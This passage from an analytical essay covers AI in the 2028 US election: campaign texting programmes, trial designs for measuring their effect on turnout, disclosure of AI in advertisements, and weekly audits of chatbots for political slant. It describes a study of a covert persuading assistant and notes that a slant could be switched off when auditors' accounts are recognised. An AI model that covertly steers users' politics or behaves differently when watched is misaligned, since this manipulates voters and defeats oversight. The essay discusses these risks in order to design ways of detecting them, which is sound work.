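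Voters already get more political messages than they want. Josh Justice, who runs the texting platform Peerly, told NPR he expected every House and Senate campaign in 2026 to send texts, because texting is one of the few ways left to reach people directly. Campaigns in 2028 will text for the same reason, and each extra text makes voters less likely to reply to any one of them. The 1.8% take-up came from a spring judicial election with little other campaigning, so take-up in a battleground state in October is more likely to be lower than higher.

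People can also avoid politics in a chatbot more easily than in a commercial, and a company that pushed its politics harder might make its product worse. Velez and colleagues reran 437 opening messages from users of their covert assistant, this time instructing the assistant to argue openly. A model that predicts which replies users prefer scored the open replies 0.41 standard deviations lower than the covert replies.

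The strongest reason to expect a small effect is that the two campaigns' programmes would largely cancel out. In 2028 both nominees will be able to afford a texting programme that costs less than a few days of television, so only a large difference in quality or reach between the two could change the winner. If one programme moved 14,600 votes, as in the 10% take-up case, and the other moved 20% more, the net gain would be about 2,900 votes.

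Harari's forecast for 2028 is too vague to bet on, but forecasters could bet on narrower questions. One is whether either nominee's campaign will report more than a million two-way AI conversations by election day, 7 November 2028. Another is whether a randomised trial will find that such conversations raised turnout.

### Measurements that could detect an effect

The usual way to measure a texting programme is to leave a random group of voters untexted and compare turnout. This is hard to do for AI texting, because a programme like Wisconsin's would probably raise turnout by only about 0.05 percentage points. Detecting that reliably would take roughly 15 million people in each group, or about a fifth as many people in total as voted in 2024. Adjusting for past turnout would reduce the number needed, but it would still be larger than one state's list.

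Randomising later in the process works much better. Everyone gets the same opening text, and the software randomly assigns half of the people who reply to a conversation with the AI and the other half to a fixed reply with a link. Canvassing researchers use a similar design, in which some of the people who open the door hear about an unrelated subject. The comparison leaves out the 98% who ignored the text. With this design, the Wisconsin programme could have detected a 2.5-point effect on turnout from the 21,316 conversations its organisers counted. Campaigns and vendors would have to agree to the design when they sign contracts for 2028. They could try it first in 2027, when Kentucky, Louisiana and Mississippi elect governors.

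This design would miss people who switched candidates, because turnout records show only whether someone voted. Researchers could survey both halves afterwards, but many people wouldn't answer and some would misreport. Or a campaign could text people in only a random half of precincts and compare the official counts. If take-up matched Wisconsin's, the expected difference in the margin would be about 0.05 points, far less than a precinct's vote normally shifts between elections, so the trial would detect only a programme with much higher take-up.

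Vendors' logs would supply the missing take-up figures. A log with the time and length of each exchange would show which of the two counts of the Wisconsin conversations was right. It would need to cover the whole campaign, because people can text the number back at any time, as Convos co-founder Tom Carroll told KSL. Santalucia told NPR that candidates don't want to share their "secret sauce", so states that already require AI disclosure in campaign texts would probably have to demand the logs. An independent body would have to remove voters' names, since the replies reveal political views. Logs can't show who would have voted the same way without the conversation, and covert operators won't submit any.

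Researchers now identify AI in political advertisements by eye or from a label. Sponsors could instead declare AI use when they buy the slot. Broadcasters already have to keep public files on political advertising, so the declaration would add one line to an existing form. This would require the FCC to revive a rule like the one it proposed in 2024, or Congress to pass one, and online platforms to add the same field to their advertisement archives. These records would miss fakes that people post for free, and they would show spending but not its effect on votes. To measure that effect, a campaign would have to randomise where its advertisements run, as Rick Perry's did in 2006. Texas has only about 20 media markets, so a test in one state would detect only large effects.

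Auditing chatbots needs the least cooperation. Universities, newspapers or nonprofits would ask each major assistant the same election questions every week, posing as different kinds of voters, and look for sudden changes. Velez and colleagues recommend such audits. Their own assistant mentioned basic income in about one of every nine opportunities, so 100 audit conversations about jobs or taxes would have turned up around 11 mentions. To detect a subtler change, such as a rise from 50% to 52% in the share of answers that favour one candidate, auditors would need about 10,000 answers from before the change and another 10,000 from after it, which software can collect cheaply.

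The auditors would have to start in 2027 to have a baseline from before the primaries. They would also need to test the consumer apps, since a company may not give its app the same instructions as the version it sells to developers. An audit would miss a slant that appears only for users with a long history on the app, or one that the company switches off when it recognises the auditors' accounts. It also can't show how many people asked the same questions or changed their vote because of the answers.
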